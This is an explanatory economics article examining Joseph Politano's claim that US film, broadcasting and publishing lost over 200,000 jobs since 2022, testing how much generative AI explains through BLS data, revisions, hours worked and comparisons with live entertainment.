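# The Apricitas analysis of AI and job losses in American media, film and the arts

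## What did the Apricitas analysis say?

American employment in film, television, publishing and other media has fallen since 2022, the year in which ChatGPT brought generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or video on request) to a mass public. In *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class* (2026), the economic analyst Joseph Politano put the loss at more than 200,000 jobs in four years and asked how much of it was due to AI. He published the article on 27 September 2026 in his newsletter, Apricitas Economics. Technology sites reported its central figure within two days, and the radio programme Marketplace did so on 8 October in *What AI is doing to jobs in creative fields* (2026).

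Politano used to work at the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the federal agency that produces the job figures behind the article, according to NMHC's *Joseph Politano*, a short biography from a housing trade association. Money's *Joey Politano* (2022) reports that he started the newsletter because the Bureau job bored him, and that it had 17,000 subscribers by December 2022. By the time of the article it had more than 80,000 readers. The passages on job losses are data journalism. Politano charts and interprets official figures but does not use a statistical model to separate one cause from another.

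### The claims

Politano reports that the United States lost more than 200,000 jobs over four years in what he calls "creative" industries, meaning media, film, design and arts businesses. About 50,000 of those losses came in the latest year. He writes that losses have hovered around that number each year, but he also sees them speeding up in recent months and finds no sign of an end.

Politano finds only two earlier stretches in which media jobs disappeared at a similar rate for a similar time, the recessions of 2001 and 2008. As Politano says, there is no general recession to explain the losses this time, but the wider job market was weak. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Payroll employment rose 162,000 in August 2026* (2026), the economy gained an average of 31,000 jobs a month over the preceding twelve months, which is very little for a country with more than 150 million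 jobs. Slow hiring everywhere could account for some of the weakness in media, and Politano does not discuss it alongside the other possible causes.

Nearly half of the lost jobs were in film and sound recording, the official industry group that covers film and TV production, post-production, distribution, cinemas and recorded music. Politano says Hollywood lost more than 100,000 jobs, almost a third of its total, and that employment in the summer of 2026 was lower than at any time since the 2008 recession. Written publishing had the next largest loss, at more than 70,000 jobs. Together the two lost over 170,000, so the other industries, including broadcasting, streaming and graphic design, probably lost some tens of thousands combined.

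Politano says the history of job losses differs considerably between industries. Newspapers and magazines have been cutting staff for decades, so part of the decline in publishing jobs continues a trend that began before generative AI. Employment in live broadcasting, streaming and graphic design was fairly stable before the recent downturn. Film and sound recording has lost jobs over the last three years at an almost unprecedented pace.

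The main evidence for AI's role in the job losses is that every digital subsector is shrinking while in-person entertainment keeps growing. Politano calls this "perhaps the clearest evidence of AI's influence". The caution is warranted, since an audience that moved from television to social media would also leave concerts and museums unaffected.

Inquisitr's *U.S. employers shed 6,000 jobs even as unemployment rate falls to 4%* (2026) reports that film and music employment rose in November 2026, while American employers as a whole shed 6,000 jobs. The rise runs against the claim that the losses show no sign of abating, but a four-year decline can easily include a few months of gains. Single-month figures are also noisy. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technical Notes for the Current Employment Statistics Survey*, the standard error on a one-month change is about 13,000 jobs for the whole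 information sector, which includes film, broadcasting and publishing.

### How much does Politano blame on AI?

Politano does not give a figure for AI's share of these losses. He says the exact amount is "extremely difficult" to prove, for two reasons. First, media companies keep quiet about their use of AI because they fear a public backlash and want to protect their copyrights. American law grants copyright only to works with a human author, so a studio that publicizes its use of AI invites doubt about what it owns. Second, consolidation in Hollywood, the offshoring of production, and the long shift of audiences from traditional media to social media creators have hit the same businesses at the same time.

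Axios (2026) had come to much the same view on 8 September, in a report on the whole information sector. The sector, which also includes telecoms and data processing, had lost about 370,000 jobs, or 12%, since its 2022 peak. Axios judged the decline too complicated to blame simply on AI, though it found that explanation tempting. For film, it pointed to consolidation and production leaving the country, as Politano later did, and to the end of the boom in streaming content.

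The article still leans towards AI as an explanation. It opens with machines that can produce novels, images and music at very low cost, and Politano ends the account of the losses by asking whether further progress in AI will "continue displacing workers in creative industries", which implies that the displacement has already begun. Politano seems to suspect that AI played a real part in the losses and to think the pattern across industries supports that suspicion, but does not claim to have measured AI's effect.

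Some of the coverage kept that caution. In *Creative Jobs Have Plummeted Amid the AI Boom*, Gil (2026) wrote on the technology site Gizmodo that Politano does not conclusively hold AI responsible for all the lost jobs, and listed the rival causes. Gil also reports that Politano points to the tech sector, which added nearly 300,000 jobs in 2022 and then entered what he describes as its longest labour-market downturn. According to Gil, Politano looks for reasons to hope in earlier upheavals, including the music business after the file-sharing service Napster, and BookTok, the part of TikTok where readers recommend novels and that has helped revive book sales. Politano suggests, in words Gil quotes, that AI might have "totally unpredictable spillovers" of the same kind.

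The site Futurism went much further on the same day, 29 September. Wilkins (2026), in *Creative Industries Have Been Eviscerated by AI, Data Shows*, repeated Politano's totals and described the four years as the period since ChatGPT became available, but left out the difficulty of proof and all three rival causes. The headline is wrong about the data, because the Bureau's figures give the number of jobs in an industry in a given month and don't record why employers cut them. The timing is also looser than Wilkins suggests. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and employment in film and TV production had peaked in October, according to Gioino (2026), in *Creative class guru Richard Florida confronts 189k job wipeout*, a report for Fortune.

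Gioino also asked Richard Florida, the urbanist who coined the phrase "creative class" in a 2002 book, about Politano's argument. Florida was not sure that the numbers were right, and he expected AI to make certain kinds of creative work more valuable. Gioino's own tally of Bureau data was similar to Politano's, at about 189,000 jobs lost in three media sectors.

### What the Bureau counts as a job

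The Bureau of Labor Statistics gets its monthly job figures by industry from a survey of employers, the Current Employment Statistics (CES) survey. The survey covers about 122,000 businesses and government agencies with some 666,000 worksites, according to the Bureau's *CES Frequently Asked Questions*. Each employer reports how many people received pay for any part of the pay period that includes the 12th of the month. Each of those people counts as one payroll job, whether part-time or full-time. Someone on the payrolls of two employers counts twice, so the total is a number of jobs, not people.

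The payroll figures leave out the self-employed because the Bureau draws its sample from unemployment insurance records, which do not cover them. This matters more in the arts than in most fields, because so many writers, illustrators and musicians work for themselves. The count does not change when a magazine stops commissioning a freelance illustrator, but it falls by one if the magazine lays off a staff illustrator and then buys the same drawings from that person as a freelancer. The figures can therefore understate or overstate the damage to creative workers, and it is hard to know in advance which error is larger.

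Strikes also distort the figures, because workers on strike for a whole pay period aren't counted until they return, even though their jobs still exist. Hollywood's writers and actors both struck in 2023. Comparing 2022 with 2026 avoids the resulting dip, but the monthly chart shows a plunge and partial recovery that have nothing to do with technology.

The Bureau adopted a new version of its industry classification with the January 2023 data, which brought major revisions to the information sector, so a comparison across that date is sound only if both figures use the same version. The monthly numbers are also provisional. Once a year the Bureau corrects them against a much fuller count, based largely on employers' tax reports, so the latest year of losses is the part of Politano's total most likely to change.

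The Bureau also runs a survey of about 60,000 households, which counts people and includes many of the self-employed. But a monthly change in national employment has to reach about 563,000 to be statistically significant in the household survey, compared with about 116,000 in the employer survey. The household survey is therefore too imprecise to track monthly changes in an industry with a few hundred thousand workers.

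### Industry and occupation

The Bureau assigns each worksite to an industry according to its main activity and counts all the jobs there in that industry, whatever the workers' occupations. An accountant at a film studio therefore has a job in the film industry, and a graphic designer at a bank has one in finance.

Politano's 200,000 is a count by industry. It includes studio accountants and cinema popcorn sellers but excludes designers, copywriters and video editors who work for banks, hospitals or supermarket chains. The count is the right measure of Hollywood's health, but it is less suited to measuring the effects of AI. Generative AI performs tasks such as drafting text or retouching pictures, which belong to particular occupations, whatever the industry. If AI halved the demand for designers at banks, those losses would not appear in any creative industry's figures. If a studio ran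 out of money and closed, its accountants' jobs would be counted as losses in the cinema industry, but that would not be evidence that AI can do accounting.

### The jobs there would have been without AI

To say how many jobs AI has cost, one needs the number that would exist if nobody had developed generative AI. Economists call this the counterfactual. The effect of AI is then a subtraction:

effect of AI on jobs = actual jobs today − jobs today without generative AI

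Politano's headline total is the number of jobs today minus the number four years ago. That change equals AI's effect only if employment would otherwise have stayed flat, and there is no reason to expect that. In a hypothetical loss of 200,000 jobs, AI would be responsible for 50,000 if mergers, offshoring and other causes would have removed 150,000 anyway. It would be responsible for 250,000, more than the whole observed fall, if the industries would have added 50,000 jobs without AI. AI could also have had no effect, or a positive one if cheaper production kept some businesses open. The payroll figures are consistent with all of these possibilities.

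Nobody can observe what would have happened without generative AI, so researchers compare work that is more exposed to it with work that is less exposed. Politano does this informally by contrasting digital with in-person work, using live entertainment as an industry that AI has mostly not affected. A closer comparison is between workers within the arts. *Creative work in the age of generative AI* presents a study from the *Journal of Cultural Economics* that sorts artistic occupations by how much of their work language models could do or help with, then tests whether earnings, employment and hours changed differently in the more exposed occupations after late 2022. Both comparisons assume that the two groups would have changed in the same way without generative AI, which is more plausible for two kinds of artist than for a film studio and a museum.

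### Replacement and audience loss

AI can cost a creative worker a job by two quite different routes.

One is replacement, in which the employer needs fewer people because AI does some of their tasks. Bagwell (2026), in *AI has taken my job*, describes a clear case. Bagwell had sold more than 300 short stories to women's magazines over 15 years when one of them emailed to say that its in-house team would use AI tools to put together future editions. This is one writer's account of one British magazine, and the lost work would not show up in any payroll survey because Bagwell was a freelance contributor.

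The other route is audience loss, where an employer sells less because AI products draw away its readers, viewers or customers. For example, Politano mentions in passing that traditional films and television are losing watch time to user-generated material, more and more of it made with AI or by AI. A studio that loses viewers this way makes fewer programmes and employs fewer people, even if it has never used an AI tool.

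Job losses from AI replacing workers should fall on the occupations whose tasks AI can do, and a survey of how companies use AI has some chance of detecting them if the companies answer honestly. Audience loss affects the whole business. When a studio cancels a series, the carpenters and drivers lose work along with the writers, so a study that compares occupations exposed to AI with unexposed ones could miss the effect entirely. Measuring audience loss doesn't depend on companies disclosing their AI use, but it is hard to tell how much of the loss is due to AI. Much of the material that competes with television comes from people filming themselves, who were winning viewers long before they had AI. A study of viewing figures would have to separate what AI added to that competition from what social media had already brought, and a single video can involve both.

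## How many creative jobs have been lost?

Film, broadcasting and publishing have lost about 190,000 jobs since 2022, according to official data, or somewhat more than 200,000 if publishing is defined more widely. Politano's total is therefore about right, and the data give little support to Richard Florida's doubt about the numbers. However, the publishing figure depends heavily on which data series is used, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics could still substantially revise its estimates of the most recent film losses.

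### The total by industry

Gioino's tally for Fortune links each number to a public series. The figures for payroll jobs in film and sound recording and in broadcasting come from the Bureau's monthly employer survey, and those for newspaper, magazine and book publishers come from an annual Bureau series.

| Industry | Start | End | Jobs at start | Jobs at end | Change | Percentage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
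| Film and sound recording | August 2022 | August 2026 | about 445,000 | 324,600 | −120,000 | −27% |
| Broadcasting and streaming | August 2022 | August 2026 | about 357,000 | 328,400 | −29,000 | −8% |
| Newspaper, magazine, book and directory publishers | 2022 average | 2025 average | 269,700 | 229,500 | −40,200 | −15% |
| All three | | | about 1,072,000 | 882,500 | −189,000 | −18% |

The August 2026 levels come from two Bureau of Labor Statistics industry pages, *Motion Picture and Sound Recording Industries* and *Broadcasting (except Internet)*. The starting figures are those levels plus the losses Gioino reports. Gioino does not give separate months for broadcasting, so they are assumed to be the same as for film. The publishing row uses the Bureau's *Employment for Information*, which has one figure a year.

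The size of the job loss in film depends heavily on the starting month. The industry had 423,800 jobs in April 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *All Employees, Motion Picture and Sound Recording Industries*, so about 21,000 of the 120,000 lost jobs had gone before either Hollywood strike began. By August 2023, with writers and actors both on strike, the industry had 390,000 jobs. Counting from that month gives a loss of only 65,000 by August 2026.

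### Why Politano's publishing figure is higher

The totals of "more than 200,000" and 189,000 lost jobs are close, but their components differ. Politano puts publishing losses at more than 70,000 jobs, compared with Gioino's 40,000, and includes graphic design, which Gioino leaves out.

Different time periods explain some of the gap in publishing. Gioino's annual series ends with the average for 2025, so it covers three years of losses, while Politano covers four. Publishers lost 17,900 jobs in 2023, 10,400 in 2024 and 11,900 in 2025. If they have kept losing about 1,000 a month, a fourth year would bring their loss to roughly 52,000 and Gioino's total to just over 200,000. That would still leave a difference of about 20,000 in publishing.

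Online publications probably account for much of the rest. The Bureau's old industry classification separated news websites with no print edition from newspaper publishing and put them in an industry called internet publishing and broadcasting. Newspaper jobs fell from nearly 458,000 in June 1990 to about 183,000 in March 2016, while jobs in internet publishing and broadcasting grew from about 30,000 to nearly 198,000, according to Bureau figures quoted in infoDOCKET's *Employment Trends in Newspaper, Periodical, and Book Publishing & Other Media* (2016). In 2023, the Bureau adopted a classification that puts online and printed newspapers in the same industry. The annual series that Gioino used still has the old industry code, so it probably misses layoffs at web-only outlets. A monthly series on the new classification would include them.

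Unlike the payroll figures, the annual series includes self-employed people and unpaid family workers, so an editor who leaves a staff job to publish alone can still be counted. This would make the annual decline smaller, though probably not enough to explain a gap of 20,000 by itself.

If Politano's 70,000 replaces the 40,000 for publishing, Gioino's three industries have lost about 219,000 jobs. Politano also attributes nearly half of all the losses to film and sound recording. If film lost 120,000 jobs, the total would be a little over 240,000, leaving about 20,000 for graphic design and smaller industries. The two counts are therefore compatible, and most of the difference comes from how publishing is defined.

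### Preliminary figures and the annual revision

The Bureau publishes its first estimate for each month before all the surveyed employers have replied. It marks the figure as preliminary and revises it in each of the next two months as late replies arrive. The revisions for film are usually small. *Film and Sound Recording Industries Shed 3,600 Jobs in June* (Manfredi, 2026), on the trade site TheWrap, gave a June total of 321,700, and by October that figure was 322,300.

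Revisions to the monthly job figures can be almost as large as the monthly changes themselves. The preliminary figure for film and sound recording in October 2026 was 328,400. The next report, on 4 December, showed a gain of 1,700 jobs to 331,700 in November, according to Inquisitr, which means the Bureau had raised October's figure by 1,600 to 330,000. The same report cut national payroll gains for September and October by a combined 78,000 jobs, as PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) notes.

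The annual revision can be far larger because an error in one month's estimate carries over into the next. Each month the Bureau measures the change in jobs at the employers that reply, makes an allowance for businesses that have opened or closed, and applies the result to the previous month's level. Each February it resets its estimate for March of the previous year to the fuller count from tax reports and adjusts the months on either side to fit.

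In December 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *All Employees, Motion Picture and Sound Recording Industries* put the industry's employment for November 2025 at 392,000 jobs. In February 2026, the Bureau put the same month at 349,500. Most of the 42,500 difference almost certainly comes from the annual revision, which removed about a tenth of the industry's jobs from the official count. Only the December figure is seasonally adjusted, but seasonal swings can't explain a difference that large, because the unadjusted figures varied by only about 16,000 between September 2025 and January 2026.

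That revision raised the estimated job losses in film and sound recording between August 2022 and November 2025 from about 53,000 to about 95,000. Politano and Gioino could not have written the same articles a year earlier, because official data then showed a much milder decline in Hollywood.

Broadcasting had no comparable jump. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *All Employees, Broadcasting and Content Providers* showed 334,000 jobs for December 2025 just before the annual revision and 334,200 for March 2026 after it. Film may be harder to survey because producers often set up a company for a single project and close it when the project ends.

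TheWrap's *Film and Sound Recording Industries Shed 1,100 Jobs in March* (2026) gives a revised level of 350,700 for March 2025, the last month the Bureau has checked against the fuller count. So about 94,000 of film's 120,000 lost jobs are based on solid data. The other 26,000, from March 2025 to August 2026, are a survey estimate that the Bureau will not correct until early 2027. If the survey is again wrong by a tenth, that loss could more than double or disappear.

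### Are the losses slowing?

For film and sound recording, the figures since the summer run against Politano's claim that the losses showed no sign of abating.

| Month of 2026 | Film and sound recording | Broadcasting and streaming |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June | 322,300 | 336,400 |
| July | 330,400 | 333,400 |
| August | 324,600 | 328,400 |
| September | 325,200 | not given |
| October | 330,000 | 325,700 |
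| November | 331,700 | 323,500 |

The October figures can be calculated from the November levels and the changes Inquisitr reports. Gioino says film employment in June was the lowest since 1995, apart from the pandemic. By November the industry had regained 9,400 jobs, or about 3%, which reduced its loss since August 2022 to 113,000 jobs, or 25%.

Film's job losses had been slowing. The industry lost about 3,000 jobs a month between August 2022 and March 2025, and about 1,500 a month from then until August 2026. The strikes don't explain the difference, because they had ended more than a year before March 2025.

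Job losses have sped up in broadcasting, which lost 3,600 jobs in the fifteen months to June 2026 and 12,900 in the next five. Film and broadcasting together had 653,000 jobs in August and 655,200 in November, as film's recovery roughly offset broadcasting's decline. If publishing employment stayed at its 2025 level, the three industries had lost about 187,000 jobs by November, almost the same number as in Gioino's count.

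The monthly data are much less useful for publishing because the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *All Employees, Publishing Industries* includes software publishers, which have far more employees than newspaper, magazine and book publishers do. The series fell from 893,400 in June to 880,000 in October, but the 13,400 lost jobs could have been mostly programming jobs or mostly journalism jobs.

Losses have also slowed across the information sector. According to Wolf Street's *Where Are the Jobs?* (2026), a commentary on the December report, the sector had 2.74 million jobs in November, 109,000 fewer than a year earlier but only 7,000 fewer than three months earlier. At the full year's pace, it would have lost about 27,000 in three months. "No sign of abating" no longer describes the data well, though it's too early to say the decline has ended, particularly with the annual revision still to come.

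Politano's figure of about 50,000 lost jobs in the latest year is also hard to reproduce from these three industries. According to TheWrap, film lost 13,300 jobs and broadcasting lost 5,800 in the year to March 2026. Adding the 11,900 jobs that publishers lost between 2024 and 2025 gives only 31,000. Politano's year ended later and included August, when film and broadcasting together lost 10,800 jobs. Graphic design and online publications would have to account for most of the remaining losses.

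### The recessions of 2001 and 2008

Politano's comparison with the recessions of 2001 and 2008 covers media as a whole, but the same comparison gives very different results for film and publishing.

| Industry | Period | Change in jobs | Percentage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film and sound recording | 2001 to 2003 | −25,000 | −6% |
| Film and sound recording | August 2022 to August 2026 | −120,000 | −27% |
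| Publishers | 2000 to 2003 | −107,400 | −13% |
| Publishers | 2007 to 2010 | −152,100 | −22% |
| Publishers | 2015 to 2018 | −86,000 | −20% |
| Publishers | 2022 to 2025 | −40,200 | −15% |

The recent decline in film jobs is much worse than the one around 2001. Film and sound recording went from 402,000 employees in 2001 to 377,000 in 2003, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Full-time and part-time employees* series.

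The 2008 recession can't have been as bad for film either. The industry had about 376,000 employees in 2006, and if Gioino is right about June 2026, it never fell as low as 322,300 in the years after 2008. Even a fall from 376,000 to 322,300 would have been a loss of only 54,000 jobs, or 14%. The two agencies count slightly differently, and employment may have risen a little in 2007, but neither effect is large enough to change this conclusion.

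Publishers, by contrast, have lost far fewer jobs since 2022 than in either the 2001 or the 2008 recession. In percentage terms, the decline is close to the one in 2001 and much smaller than the one in 2008. It is also slower than the decline between 2015 and 2018, when there was no recession and no ChatGPT. Some of those earlier losses reflect a move to websites that the old classification counted elsewhere, so they overstate the decline of written media as a whole. Still, nothing in this series suggests that publishers lost jobs unusually fast after 2022.

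Adding film and publishing together gives a rough test of Politano's claim. The two industries have lost about 160,000 jobs, or 22%, since 2022, compared with about 114,000, or 9%, between 2000 and 2004. Publishers alone lost 162,000 between 2007 and 2011, so the two industries together probably lost at least as many jobs in the 2008 recession as they have since 2022. But they employed many more people then, so the percentage loss was probably smaller, between 15% and 20%.

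Politano is right to compare the recent job losses with those in the two recessions, and in percentage terms they may well be worse than both. When publishers were cutting jobs in the 2010s, online media were growing and film employment was fairly healthy, so media employment as a whole held up better. The deciding change came after 2022, when film employment fell too, without a general recession.

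### Fewer hours of work

Counting part-time and full-time jobs the same way is a serious limitation in film, where crews work from project to project. If a camera assistant goes from fifteen days of work a month to five, the number of payroll jobs may not change.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics also estimates total hours worked, including those of the self-employed. The table shows its *Hours Worked for Information* beside the matching employment index from its *Employment for Information*. Both cover the film and video industries, which are the film and sound recording industries excluding music.

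| Year | Hours worked (millions) | Change | Employment (2017 = 100) | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 735 | | 89.4 | |
| 2022 | 784 | +7% | 100.0 | +12% |
| 2023 | 660 | −16% | 92.1 | −8% |
| 2024 | 589 | −11% | 85.3 | −7% |
| 2025 | 565 | −4% | 84.1 | −1% |

Between 2022 and 2025, hours fell by 28% and employment by 16%. Total hours are the number of jobs multiplied by the average hours per job, so the average must have fallen too:

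0.72 (hours) ≈ 0.84 (jobs) × 0.86 (hours per job)

The average job involved about 14% fewer hours in 2025 than in 2022. Roughly half of the lost work came from jobs that disappeared and the other half from shorter hours in the jobs that remained. The total loss was 219 million hours a year, equal to about 109,000 full-time jobs at 2,000 hours each.

The strikes account for part of the drop in hours in 2023. But hours fell another 11% in 2024, when the strikes were over and the industry should have rebounded. The decline slowed sharply in 2025, which fits the slower loss of payroll jobs.

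Working hours also differ between creative industries, so their job losses are not directly comparable. Employees in film and sound recording worked an average of about 25 hours a week in the summer of 2026, while those in broadcasting worked about 36. A lost broadcasting job therefore removes more paid work, on average, than a lost film or sound recording job, but each counts as one in the 189,000.

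According to the Bureau's productivity estimates for film and sound recording, output rose by 3.7% in 2023 while hours of work fell steeply, so output per hour jumped by 21%. The strikes are a more likely cause than generative AI, because they stopped new production while the industry kept earning money from films and programmes it had already made. It was also very early for generative AI to have had such a large effect. In 2024 output fell by 1.4%, and output per hour rose by another 6.7%.

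Payroll figures also don't track what happened to the people who lost their jobs. The Bureau's household survey put unemployment among people whose last job was in film and sound recording at 7.9% in July 2026 and 19.3% in October, even though payrolls rose that month. The survey's sample for this industry is tiny, so the jump from 10.7% to 19.3% in a single month is probably mostly noise. Wolf Street suggests that many workers from the information sector now do similar work at sites that belong to other industries. It gives no figures, but if this is common in film or publishing, some of the 189,000 jobs moved to other industries rather than disappearing.

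## Does growth in live entertainment point to AI?

The growth of live entertainment is weak evidence that AI caused the losses in film and media. Jobs in concerts, theatre and sport were already growing faster than jobs in film production before 2020, and part of their growth since 2022 was a rebound from the pandemic. Live entertainment jobs fell in the year to October 2026.

Politano makes the argument in a single sentence. Written out in full, it has three premises and a conclusion:

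1. Every digital part of the creative industries is losing jobs.
2. In-person entertainment is gaining jobs.
3. Generative AI can do much of the work in digital industries and little of the work at a live event.
4. So AI is probably one cause of the digital losses.

The premise about what AI can do is the safest. Gallup gives AI exposure scores of about 0.70 for music directors and composers and 0.04 for dancers. The claim that every digital industry is shrinking is less secure. Specialized design services, which include graphic, interior and industrial design, gained 4,000 jobs in the year to October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, though graphic design itself could still have shrunk. But even if all three premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because other things besides AI might also affect digital and live work differently.

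### Difference-in-differences

Economists have a standard method for comparisons like this, called difference-in-differences. They take the change in a group that the new technology affects and subtract the change over the same period in a group it doesn't affect. Politano doesn't do this calculation, but the figures needed for it exist.

| Industry | August 2022 | August 2026 | Change | Percentage |
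| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film and sound recording | about 445,000 | 324,600 | −120,000 | −27% |
| Performing arts and spectator sports | about 518,000 | 589,800 | +72,000 | +14% |

Gioino reports that performing arts and sports gained about 67,000 jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated August 2026 employment at 584,700 in *Performing Arts, Spectator Sports, and Related Industries*. Together with the reported gain, that implies a starting level of about 518,000. The Bureau has since raised the August figure to 589,800, so the gain is now closer to 72,000.

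The calculation is then:

−27% − 14% = −41 percentage points

Read literally, this means AI reduced film employment by 41% of its 2022 level, or about 180,000 jobs. But the industry lost only 120,000. The larger number depends on the assumption that film would have grown by 14% without AI, as live entertainment did, and would now have more than 500,000 jobs.

The parallel trends assumption is that, without AI, both groups would have changed by the same percentage. Researchers usually check this by looking at whether the two groups followed similar trends before AI arrived.

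### The trends before 2020

Before the pandemic, employment grew in live entertainment but barely changed in film. Performing arts, sports and museums had 537,000 employees in 2010 and 700,000 in 2019, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which is growth of about 3% a year. Film and TV production had 241,100 jobs in March 2016 and 244,800 in February 2020. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Picture this* (2026), a short review of ten years of film employment, describes both production and cinemas as essentially flat in the years before the pandemic.

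A simple correction is to compare each group with its own earlier trend. At its earlier rate of 3% a year, live entertainment would have gained a little under 13% in four years, and it gained 14%. Film would have stayed about level, but it lost 27%. The corrected gap is about 28 points, and the fall in film jobs accounts for 27 of them. Including live entertainment adds almost nothing to the comparison because it grew at roughly its earlier rate.

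The correction depends on which years are used to set the trend. The same series grew by only 7% in total between 2000 and 2010, and recent growth looks unusually fast by that standard. The 2010s are probably the better guide, since musicians had come to rely much more on concerts by then, but using the longer history would give a larger gap.

### How much of the growth was recovery?

August 2022 is an awkward month to start from because live entertainment was still recovering from the pandemic. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2022) put leisure and hospitality 1.2 million jobs, or 7.2%, below its February 2020 level. The Bureau's *Current Employment Statistics Highlights* (2022) put the information sector, which includes film and publishing, 129,000 jobs above its February 2020 level. Arts, entertainment and recreation was still 7.4% below its February 2020 level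 in September, according to the U.S. Travel Association's *Leisure & Hospitality Employment Update* (2022).

But most jobs in that last category are at places such as casinos, gyms and amusement parks, and performing arts and sports had recovered further. They averaged 519,000 payroll jobs in 2019, according to DPE's *Employment in the Arts, Entertainment, and Media Industries* (2024), a data summary from a coalition of professional workers' unions. Their August 2022 level was almost the same. Film and sound recording was also back at its 2019 level, with 443,000 jobs then and 445,000 in August 2022. Starting the comparison in 2019 therefore gives a gap of about 40 points, nearly the same as before. This supports Politano's argument, because the contrast isn't just a result of starting when live events were at a low point.

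Still, returning to the 2019 level was not a full recovery for an industry that had been growing by 3% a year. If that trend had continued, performing arts and sports would have had about 567,000 jobs by August 2022, so they were roughly 9% short.

The timing of the growth also looks like a rebound. The Bureau of Economic Analysis series, which includes museums, rose by 8% in 2023 and 6% in 2024, about twice its earlier pace or more. In New York the slowdown is clearer. Performing arts and sports jobs there rose by 44% in 2022, 6% in 2023, 4% in 2024 and 1% in 2025, according to FRED's *All Employees* series for the state. (FRED is the data site of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, which republishes official statistics.)

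National payrolls have since fallen:

| Industry | October 2025 | October 2026 | Change | Percentage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film and sound recording | 348,000 | 328,400 | −19,600 | −5.6% |
| Performing arts and spectator sports | 605,000 | 592,900 | −12,100 | −2.0% |
| Amusement, gambling and recreation | 1,911,600 | 1,882,600 | −29,000 | −1.5% |
| Museums and historical sites | 181,000 | 184,400 | +3,400 | +1.9% |

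These figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' report for October, before the Bureau raised that month's film figure to 330,000. Of the three in-person industries, only museums grew. Politano wrote in late September that in-person entertainment was "still growing at a healthy pace", but the August estimate for performing arts and sports was already about 20,000 jobs below the December 2025 figure of 604,400 in FRED's *All Employees, Performing Arts, Spectator Sports, and Related Industries*.

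The monthly series is noisy. It rose by 27,600 jobs between January and April 2026, then lost the whole gain by June. The annual revision could also change the apparent trend. Vertical IQ's *Performing Arts Groups*, an industry profile based on official data, shows flat employment at performing arts groups over the year to June 2026, so employment may have plateaued rather than declined.

The gap between film and live entertainment grew by about 12 percentage points a year between August 2022 and October 2025, but by less than 4 points in the following year. AI tools improved a great deal over that time. If they were the main reason for the gap, it would probably have widened faster as they got better, unless studios cut most of the jobs the tools could replace very early, which seems unlikely.

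### Who works in live entertainment?

The official group covers much more than performers. It includes theatre companies and orchestras, sports teams, event promoters, agents, and independent artists and writers. Its payrolls in 2025 included 32,640 ushers, lobby attendants and ticket takers, compared with 21,540 musicians and singers.

FRED's *Employment for Arts, Entertainment, and Recreation* gives annual totals that include the self-employed, with separate series for performing arts companies, spectator sports and independent artists. Subtracting those three from the total leaves promoters and agents.

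| Part of the group | 2019 | 2022 | 2024 | Change, 2022 to 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Performing arts companies | 160,800 | 167,300 | 177,500 | +10,200 |
| Spectator sports | 218,500 | 176,800 | 191,200 | +14,400 |
| Promoters and agents | 217,000 | 183,400 | 225,800 | +42,400 |
| Independent artists, writers and performers | 324,000 | 456,800 | 427,400 | −29,400 |
| Whole group | 920,300 | 984,300 | 1,021,900 | +37,600 |

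The row for promoters and agents is approximate, because the sports and independent-artist figures come from an older release than the total. Even so, most of the growth came from sports and event promotion, which had fallen the furthest. Together they were 17% below their 2019 level in 2022 and still 4% below it in 2024. Performing arts companies, which are closest to what most people mean by the live arts, added only about 10,000 jobs.

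Employment of independent artists fell by 6% between 2022 and 2024, after rising by 41% in the previous three years. Wilkins wrote in Futurism that it had "plummeted". FRED's *Hours Worked for Arts, Entertainment, and Recreation* also fell, by 5% over the same two years, and then recovered in 2025 to slightly above its 2022 level.

Data from California support Wilkins more strongly. Payroll jobs in the same industry fell from 21,300 in 2024 to 18,600 in 2025, according to FRED's *All Employees* series for California, and Otis College's *Creative Economy Annual Report* lists independent artists and performers among Los Angeles County's worst-performing creative sectors. But a 13% fall in a small payroll count, in the state that Hollywood's decline hit hardest, is weak evidence of how independent artists are doing nationally.

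Independent artists also complicate the comparison. They are counted in the group that is supposed to be unaffected by AI, but they include novelists and illustrators, whose work AI can imitate. Their losses would make live entertainment look weaker and the gap look smaller. The payroll figures leave out most of these artists because they are self-employed, which limits this effect.

An error in the other direction is also possible. Richard Florida told Gioino that AI is automating manual and cognitive work while making social skills more valuable. If he is right, AI created some of the new jobs at live events, and difference-in-differences would wrongly count those as jobs AI destroyed in film.

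### Cinemas and cheap distribution

Other technologies besides AI also affect digital and live work differently. A film, song or article costs almost nothing to copy and send over the internet, while a concert needs a crew in the building every night. Piracy, streaming and social media have therefore put more pressure on digital work than on live work. Offshoring does the same, since a studio can shoot a series abroad for American viewers, but a Chicago basketball team needs ushers at its arena.

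Cinemas help separate these explanations, because their work is in-person but the films they show are also available at home. Cinema employment fell 5%, from 122,600 jobs in July 2022 to 116,900 in February 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. If in-person work were enough to bring growth, cinemas should have grown along with concerts, especially as they were still 15% below their February 2020 level. Their recovery stalled in the summer of 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. Home viewing is a more natural explanation than AI, though the strikes also left cinemas with fewer films to show.

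Cinemas offer the AI argument some support. Employment in film and TV production fell by 34% over the same period, so in-person jobs at cinemas held up far better than production jobs in the same business. But offshoring production would have the same effect, because American cinemas can show films made abroad.

Movie theaters also make the division between the two groups less clear, since they accounted for about a third of the jobs in film and sound recording in late 2025. A large part of the industry that Politano treats as digital is therefore in-person work, such as taking tickets and serving food.

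### What the contrast rules out

A defender of Politano could reply that the internet is too old to explain a change that began in 2022. Streaming and social media were already large businesses between 2016 and 2020, when employment in film production was flat. The change must therefore have a newer cause, and generative AI was new and suited to the industries that shrank.

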